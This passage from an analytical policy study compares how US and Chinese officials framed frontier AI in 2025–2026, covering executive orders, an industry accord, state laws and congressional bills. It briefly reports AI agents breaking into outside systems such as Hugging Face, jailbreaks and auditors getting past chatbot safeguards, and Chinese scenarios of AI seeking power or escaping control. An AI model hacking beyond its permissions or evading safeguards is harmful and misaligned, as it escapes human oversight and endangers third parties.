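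The method of identifying models is also less open. A company could compare its training run with a published number under Biden's order, but under Trump's it has to ask the NSA, which applies a test that the public cannot see. A reasonable argument for the change is that a direct test of hacking skill is a better guide to danger than computing power, and that publishing the test could help developers train models to score below the threshold or show attackers what to look for.

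Lawyers and officials disagree about how much the order changed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order contrasts Trump's partnership with industry with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points to the institutions it builds, such as the NSA's benchmarks and the review period. The law firm also considers it the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which overstates the novelty because the Action Plan had already directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models. The NSA's authority to decide which models count was new.

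The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time allowed is too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in government systems would create a target for spies. Funding was also uncertain because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

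### What the agencies produced by August

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework. An official confirmed early that month that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The order required secrecy only for the benchmarking process, so keeping the framework confidential was a separate decision.

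On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was one of the two groups at the head of the list of signatories. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts, but argues that the public should know the standards and procedures because early access gives the government influence over who else can use a model. Congress would also need to see the framework to write a law based on it.

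The letter's other main argument is that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller rivals cannot prepare for them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview. The signatories still appealed to rivalry with China, telling Trump that public debate would help the United States keep its lead in the AI race.

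The framework was still confidential the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His remark does not show what the reviewers tested, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

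### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

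- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
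- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal teams and the outside evaluators.

The accord's first layer covers a broader range of hazards than the June order. It again includes biological and chemical threats, and it treats a model's own unintended conduct as a danger. The remedies, however, come from ordinary corporate governance, such as the internal controls, outside auditors and board committees that banks and listed companies have long used to prevent fraud and accounting errors. None of the four layers gives the NSA or any other security agency a role, or requires a company to report to the government.

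The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so one company's audit could be much stricter than another's. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings carry legal risk, since plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

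A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that publicly makes these commitments and breaks them. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord because companies can choose an auditor without a government licensing system, but objects that it does not settle when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Both routes are uncertain. A promise to maintain "robust" controls is vague, and a regulator would struggle to prove a breach.

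Crowell & Moring see the accord as a move away from the government review that Trump had ordered in June. The June order remained in force, though, and like the accord it was voluntary. It differs from the accord in having government agencies, rather than the companies and their chosen evaluators, examine the models. Biden had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, in July and September 2023, before he imposed reporting duties that October. Trump imposed no comparable requirements when he signed the accord.

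On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. According to Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute, puts no duties on private parties and for now gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. The order makes word counts harder to compare over time, because "artificial intelligence" may largely vanish from new American documents without any change in what officials think of the technology.

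### Which framing for which danger

The table lists the dangers each text presents in each framing. An entry in the last column means the text deals with a matter through ordinary law, markets or company governance, even if it objects to regulation.

| Text | Rivalry framing | Hazard framing | Regulatory framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Foreigners training models on American computers | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade control | Discrimination, fraud, harm to workers |
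| Biden's security memorandum, October 2024 | Foreign theft of AI, slow military adoption | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse | Little |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Loss of the American lead, chips reaching adversaries | Cyberattacks, weapons, unpredictable models | Regulation as a burden on innovation |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Loss of the American lead | None | Conflicting state laws |
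| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Theft of American know-how | Cyberattacks using advanced models | None for frontier models, with licensing disclaimed |
| Trump's security memorandum, June 2026 | Slow military adoption | Military systems that people cannot control | Dependence on a single supplier |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None in the four commitments | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Weak company controls, which audits and boards should correct |

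Only the December 2025 order omits the hazard framing. Trump's officials therefore acknowledged the dangers of the models but imposed few binding duties to address them. Rivalry helps explain why. The 2026 order justifies the review on national security grounds but keeps it short and voluntary to protect American leadership. Trump made the concern for leadership explicit when he rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Business Standard reports.

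The two security framings are hardest to separate in the NSA's role. A model that can find unknown software flaws is a hazard if criminals obtain it and an advantage if American spies use it first. The NSA does both defence and spying, so it has both reasons to want early access. The order provides for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but those limits would be in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review is purely defensive.

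### State laws on frontier developers

While federal texts relied on voluntary cooperation, several states wrote binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

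These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. California defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

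These dangers belong to the hazard framing, but four of the five markers point to ordinary regulation. A civilian office receives the reports, a statute provides the power, companies publish their plans, and the duties bind every developer above the threshold. Companies may still remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

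New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows a similar pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and places oversight within the state's financial regulator. Illinois goes further by also requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring.

These states regulate AI through ordinary law because states have no control over exports and no intelligence agencies comparable to the NSA. This does not mean that their officials consider AI less dangerous than officials in Washington do. Their laws are a clear case of what Corry called riskification.

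The state and federal approaches may eventually converge. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describe as combining internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation, much as the accord and the state laws do. California has also enacted laws to create a process for validating AI auditors. If companies use those auditors for the accord's third layer, California's process will provide the quality check that the White House omitted.

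## United States: who decided, and how, in 2026

The official texts contain the reasons Trump's officials chose to publish, but much less about who asked for each measure, who argued against it, or why the administration changed course so often. Between February and June 2026, the administration barred Anthropic from defence work, cancelled an order on testing frontier models, signed a similar order twelve days later, and took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. Public statements and court filings document some of these disputes. For others, the main evidence is what unnamed people told journalists, which deserves less confidence.

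### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Defense Department on the condition that the department not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pentagon officials replied that they planned neither use, but that a supplier should not limit the armed forces beyond what the law required.

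According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation intended for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. He said it also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its conditions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to the country and the second treated Claude as essential to it. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

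Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while that case continued.

Both sides argued publicly, so their positions and the powers involved are well documented. The cause of the dispute is less certain. RUSI mentions claims that American forces used AI models in the operation that removed Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela, and journalists citing unnamed sources linked Claude to that operation and to the worsening relationship.

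Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was close to the hazard framing because it concerned what an unreliable model might do. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto. His view prevailed inside the government, and Trump's June security memorandum made it general policy.

### The order that Trump cancelled, then signed

In the spring, some administration officials publicly compared their plans for frontier models to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to see Trump sign an order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had pressed Trump overnight to drop the order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", using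 a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster.

Trump explained publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China. The account of the overnight campaign, including Sacks's remark, comes from press reports and is harder to check. If the reports are accurate, Sacks, who had already left his post, helped as a private citizen to stop a measure that the president's staff considered ready to sign.

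The objectors won less than the cancellation suggested. The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the draft, apart from a shorter period of government access. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, so the comparison with the FDA described what some officials had wanted rather than the draft itself. It is much less clear who persuaded Trump to sign. The heads of the Treasury, the NSA and CISA may have wanted the order, since it gave their agencies leading roles, but the agencies may not have sought those roles.

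Critics of the final order disagreed about whether it was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order was not really voluntary and warned that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI. The Commerce Department's actions ten days later gave his warning some support, though the department relied on an older law.

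### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law can apply to foreign nationals inside the United States because it treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home countries.

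Lutnick based the order on concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 uses the same phrase and provides for controls on such technologies. Applying the act to a commercial chatbot was questionable because the Commerce Department had earlier advised cloud companies that letting a foreign customer run software remotely was not the same as exporting it.

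The threat was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Officials believed adversaries could exploit it, but Anthropic disagreed with them about the flaw. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, an American criminal could also have used it, and a ban based on nationality would not have prevented that.

The dispute eased around the G7 summit in France that month. RUSI reports that Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and that the company and the White House were working on a framework for judging how severe such flaws are. The models became available again after about 18 days. It remains unclear what Anthropic conceded in return. The subject of the talks suggests, but does not confirm, that the two sides had to agree on how to grade the jailbreak.

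Lutnick signed the letter, but that does not show who in the government asked for it. It arrived two days after Amodei called for mandatory testing and less than four months after Hegseth's designation. RUSI sees a pattern in which the government made Anthropic a public example of what it could do to any laboratory. The timing fits that reading but cannot prove it. The evidence would be stronger if officials had known about an equally serious flaw in a competitor's model and taken no action.

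### An intelligence director takes charge

In February and June, officials acted against one company at a time. In October, Trump created a body with a wider brief, the "Super Intelligence Force", and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had argued its case against Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If it keeps to a 120-day timetable, its report is due about 1 February 2027.

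In his announcement on social media, Trump gave the force a job much broader than security. It is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to improve Americans' lives, and it will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies as well as AI developers. Clayton's role overseeing the country's intelligence agencies makes the force look like a security measure, but he also once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and Trump may have chosen him partly for that experience. A president cannot give the force new legal power over companies by announcing it, so its influence depends on its access to Trump and on the powers its members already hold, such as Ferguson's authority to pursue deceptive business practices.

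The Justice Department set up a parallel group in a memorandum dated 13 October and published on 5 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), the group organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps investigators from interfering with one another's work, recommends priorities, deals with Clayton's force, and writes guidance on prosecutions and company compliance. It also takes over the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which Trump had created to challenge state AI laws. Two senior officials chair the group, and the FBI and the department's National Security Division take part. Prosecutors should notify the group, when it asks, before they open or settle AI cases. They do not appear to need its approval, but the extra step may slow them down.

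The memorandum lists who might misuse AI: foreign governments, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law. The list covers both rivalry and hazard, and in each case people are responsible for the harm. The same officials must also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", so they work against both those who misuse models and states that restrict the companies building them.

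### Congress after the November elections

Congress passed no general law on frontier AI while Republicans controlled both chambers, and they lost both in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities in the Congress that meets in January 2027 at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats still cannot pass most bills alone, because these need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would require at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

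Members of both parties already had plans for AI legislation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) covers two House bills, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers a third. Representatives from both parties also announced an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

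| Proposal | Who would act | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat) | Developers and outside auditors | Disclosure of risks, audits and incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat; Moran, Republican) | Department of Homeland Security | Orders to slow or shut down a system after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance |
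| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Democrat; Lawler, Republican) | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Compulsory review before release, lasting 30 days with a possible 30 more |
| SAFE AI Act outline (Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats; Maloy, Republican) | Federal officials | Civil penalties, and emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Suspension of a model that poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |

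The Gottheimer bill would make Trump's voluntary review binding. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The review would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the June order's test leaves out.

Lieu and Moran introduced the kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

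Anthropic's draft would stop the government from suspending a model by letter, as it did in June. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match those in California's law, and the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits because officials had twice restricted it, but others want them too. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a clear threshold and a hearing before a judge would make it harder for a president to punish companies he dislikes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Politico learned of the draft from three unnamed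 people, and an Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed its main points.

On 30 November Amodei went further. His proposals, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), included risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model and possibly a 60- to 90-day wait before it uses a powerful new model to build the next one. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, replied that slowing down was not enough.

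Democrats also had to decide which committee would handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper asked for a new select committee, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues write that some incoming Democratic House chairs were also lobbying against a select panel, to protect their own committees. Cruz still hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

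Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already set out a framework in October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she wants the standards agency NIST to write safety standards for the most dangerous systems, with independent audits before release. Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Homeland Security committee, plans an early hearing on AI. She can draw on new tests by government auditors, described in MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The auditors got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours of testing on each, and obtained information useful for planning an attack. They ran too few trials to compare the four systems.

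### A proposal modelled on nuclear hazards

A more unusual proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), became public on 17 November. It argues for treating AI as a national security matter without mentioning China. It names no author or sponsor and has no bill number, so it has no formal standing in Congress. Nothing in it connects it to the SAFE AI Act outline that followed two days later.

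The proposal follows the Energy Department's approach to nuclear facilities. Department staff compare the amount of radioactive material at a facility with fixed limits and assess whether an accident could cause harm beyond the site, across the site, or only close to the release. They then place the facility in one of three categories, each with its own required safeguards. The proposal also borrows from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes.

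NIST would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define AI hazard levels and the protections each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. A model with no useful hacking skill might need few precautions, while one that could take over a company's network unaided might need heavily guarded weights and restricted access.

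Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do, with full access to models and premises. While a company was still building a model, they would check whether the safeguards matched the hazard level. They would not oversee business decisions or content moderation. Suppliers for high-risk military and intelligence work would face risk assessments and independent tests, and would have to disclose known dangers. Those that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

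The nuclear comparison is weakest on measurement. A kilogram of plutonium will be as dangerous next year as it is today, and an inspector can weigh it. A model's abilities depend partly on its operator's skill and on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model and custom scaffolding to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. A hazard level that was right on release day could soon be too low. Examiners who stayed at the company could revise it, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download.

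The proposal applies its civil penalties to defence work and contains no explicit power to stop a commercial release. An examiner who found inadequate safeguards in a consumer product would need another law to act on the finding.

### Beliefs, companies, agencies and voters

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes a post in which Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and another in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". These stated views help explain why he kept the June order voluntary, but not why he signed it, or why in late September he endorsed an accord under which companies promised to control the dangers he had mocked. Either his beliefs were less firm than his posts suggested, or he was willing to accept safety measures that placed little burden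 on developers.

The influence of companies fits the timing better, though only some companies had it. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly reached Trump the night before a signing and stopped it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before Trump allowed sales of H200 chips to China. Anthropic could prevent neither the Pentagon's ban nor the June suspension. Access to the president seems to have mattered more than the quality of a company's models, but Trump may have agreed with Musk and Huang before either of them spoke to him.

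There is little direct evidence of rivalry between agencies, although the government acted inconsistently. In February the Pentagon treated Anthropic as an unsafe supplier, and in June the Commerce Department treated the company's models as technology too valuable to share with foreigners. Departments with different aims could produce that result, but so could one White House using whichever power was available. The task forces suggest that officials saw a need for coordination, which is common in any large government. A memo or a named official's account of one agency blocking another would be much stronger evidence of rivalry. There is stronger evidence of rivalry within Congress, where members openly objected to losing control of the subject during the quarrel over the select committee.

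Public opinion ran against the administration's approach for most of the year. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and only 2% think AI is advancing too slowly. Wiblin hosts a podcast that campaigns for action on AI risk, yet he ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against Republicans.

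Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) quotes an exit poll in which 56% of voters said "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, so many of them may have been thinking far more about electricity bills and land than about frontier models. All four executive decisions came before the election, and public opinion has so far most clearly affected who sits in Congress.

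### Whether rivalry with China would have predicted the reversals

In January 2026, knowing only that the United States led China in AI and wanted to keep its lead was enough to predict several things Trump would do. He rejected any long pause, kept tests short, and defended each choice by pointing to China. Even the June suspension lasted less than three weeks.

Competition with China does not easily explain the reversals. China's position barely changed between 21 May and 2 June, yet Trump cancelled an order, citing the race with China, and then signed almost the same text. A government focused on China would also hesitate to drop a leading American supplier from its own armed forces, though it might try to force that supplier to cooperate, as Hegseth threatened to do. A change of president cannot explain the reversals either, because Trump was in office throughout. Neoclassical realists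 would look to domestic politics, and the reported phone calls in May are the kind of evidence they need. But those reports concern only one night, and they explain the cancellation better than the signing.

Congress more consistently treated AI as a matter of rivalry. After the Nvidia scandal, the leaders of both parties in the House supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales, while bills on the dangers of American models still faced disputes over state law and a likely veto. Wiblin likewise expects majorities in both parties to support tighter export controls and measures to stop the theft of model weights.

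The Commerce Department's decisions are the hardest to explain by reference to China alone. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. A month after that count, the department barred every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, from using Fable 5.

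## China: one word for safety and security in the official texts

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so Chinese officials cannot signal a change of emphasis by dropping "safety" from a name, as Britain and the United States both did with their AI testing bodies in 2025. Compounds usually make the sense clear: *shipin anquan* is food safety, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity and *guojia anquan* is national security. But "AI *anquan*" has no settled meaning. Officials use it for a chatbot's errors, the theft of a model's weights, political rumours, a shortage of foreign chips, and a model that escapes human control.

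### Two sentences that change in translation

The standards committee TC260, which works under China's internet regulator, has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. One of the framework's principles is to give equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重), a word that can mean safety or security. If it means safety here, officials are balancing innovation against the risk of faulty products, as regulators commonly do, but if it means security, they are weighing economic growth against the protection of the state.

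The committee TC260 used "security" in the list of principles in its own English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). But the same list makes preventing "AI safety risks" the "starting point and ultimate goal". The 2026 Chinese text repeats both phrases, using *anquan* each time.

The other sentence comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It tells officials to hold firmly to the *anquan* bottom line and to act promptly on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. Translating *anquan* as "safety" makes the bottom line sound like a minimum technical standard, while "security" makes it sound like a political limit that no company may cross. The list of risks doesn't show which translation is right, because it ranges from the public's lawful rights to human survival. The 2024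 version of the list did not mention human survival.

Diplomats also switch between the two English words. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promising in one sentence to hold to "the bottom line of security" and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Outside China, CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security" in the document's title, which differs from the title TC260 uses. Counts of "safety" and "security" in English translations of Chinese policy therefore partly reflect translators' choices.

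### The overall national security concept

Xi Jinping announced the "overall national security concept" in April 2014. Party texts describe the people's security as its purpose, political security as its root and economic security as its foundation, with military, technological, cultural and social security as supports. Political security means above all the rule of the Communist Party and the survival of the socialist system. The official list of security fields has grown from 11 to about 20 and now includes data and AI.

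Under this concept, a rumour that spreads online, a factory that cannot buy chips and a model that ignores its operators can all be national security problems. One can therefore infer less from the label alone when Beijing uses it than when Washington does. The concept also fits securitization theory awkwardly, because Buzan and his colleagues used "security" to mark a break from ordinary politics, while Chinese ministries do much of their routine work in the name of security.

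Party leaders usually pair security with development and argue that each depends on the other. This formula leaves open which should give way when they conflict. TC260's principles lean towards development: they call for equal weight but then name innovation in AI as the "first priority". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that Beijing gives more weight to development in both rhetoric and practice. However, officials have sometimes put security first. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

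### Information and social order

Those rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect on 15 August 2023 and contain the most direct duties of any text discussed here. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or undermines national unity and social stability. The rules also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

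A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If the service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service.

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what providers should test. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that developers must address 31 risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Violations of core socialist values come first on the list of risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is hard to ignore in practice because companies need to meet the regulator's standards to complete their filing.

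Sample questions partly written by one of the standard's drafters suggest how much "safety" covers. In them, Taiwan's democratization counts as a threat to national unity, and academic research could count as terrorism or extremism. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored activities. The test was small and informal, but it shows that content rules also affect answers in languages other than Chinese.

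CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* also says the standards reflect leaders' worries about content the Party finds objectionable, but it questions how closely companies will follow them as they rush to release new models.

Content control does not fit neatly into the rivalry, hazard or regulatory framing. It is meant to protect the political order, which Beijing regards as the root of national security, but it uses the methods of ordinary regulation: published rules, filings, tests and penalties that apply to a whole class of companies. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed filing, but not their test results.

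The rules also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A frontier AI laboratory could therefore train a model skilled at cyberattacks and test it internally without being subject to them. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Technological self-reliance

China's leaders also want to protect their access to technology. When Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the American chip controls, he opposed the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt AI supply chains.

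TC260 made the same complaint in its framework and listed it among AI's "inherent" safety risks, alongside hallucinations and biased training data. A chip embargo is not inherent in AI as hallucinations are, so the classification makes more sense if *anquan* means security and covers protecting the country's ability to build AI at all. The 2024 English version says "certain countries may use" such measures, while the 2026 Chinese text says they are already using them.

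The South Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, published by OhmyNews, notes that an appendix on trustworthy AI also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These principles have little to do with whether a model works properly, but they would appeal to countries caught between American and Chinese suppliers.

In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee set out its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which treat AI as both something to acquire and something to guard against. The committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as chips and basic software, and for the use of AI throughout the economy. It also listed AI with biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea as new fields in which the country must build up its national security capabilities.

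This is the clearest example of the rivalry framing in the Chinese texts. It resembles the American framing, except that Beijing mainly fears others will stop it from catching up, while Washington mainly fears losing its lead.

### Extreme risks from the models

In its first framework, TC260 mentioned loss of control only briefly, as the last item under "ethical risks". The committee wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It also warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, or design cyberweapons. It proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities passed "a certain threshold", but gave no figure.

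In the second version, published in September 2025, TC260 added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence and then seeks power. According to Sheehan and Singer, the new appendix on trustworthy AI listed human control first and required that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the committee suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" to stop a system.

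The committee now described how the danger involving weapons might arise. A model may learn dangerous material from its training data, and extremists may obtain more through retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. The committee repeated its advice to exclude sensitive weapons material from training data. It also warned for the first time that criminals could turn freely downloadable models into malicious ones, a delicate subject because Chinese companies release many such models. The only remedy it proposed for this was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

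SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes another addition, a scale of five risk levels from low to "extremely serious". Officials are to grade a system by its intelligence, its purpose and how widely it is used, whereas American thresholds depend mainly on the model itself. On the Chinese scale, a hospital's diagnostic tool could rank above a more intelligent model that only a few researchers use.

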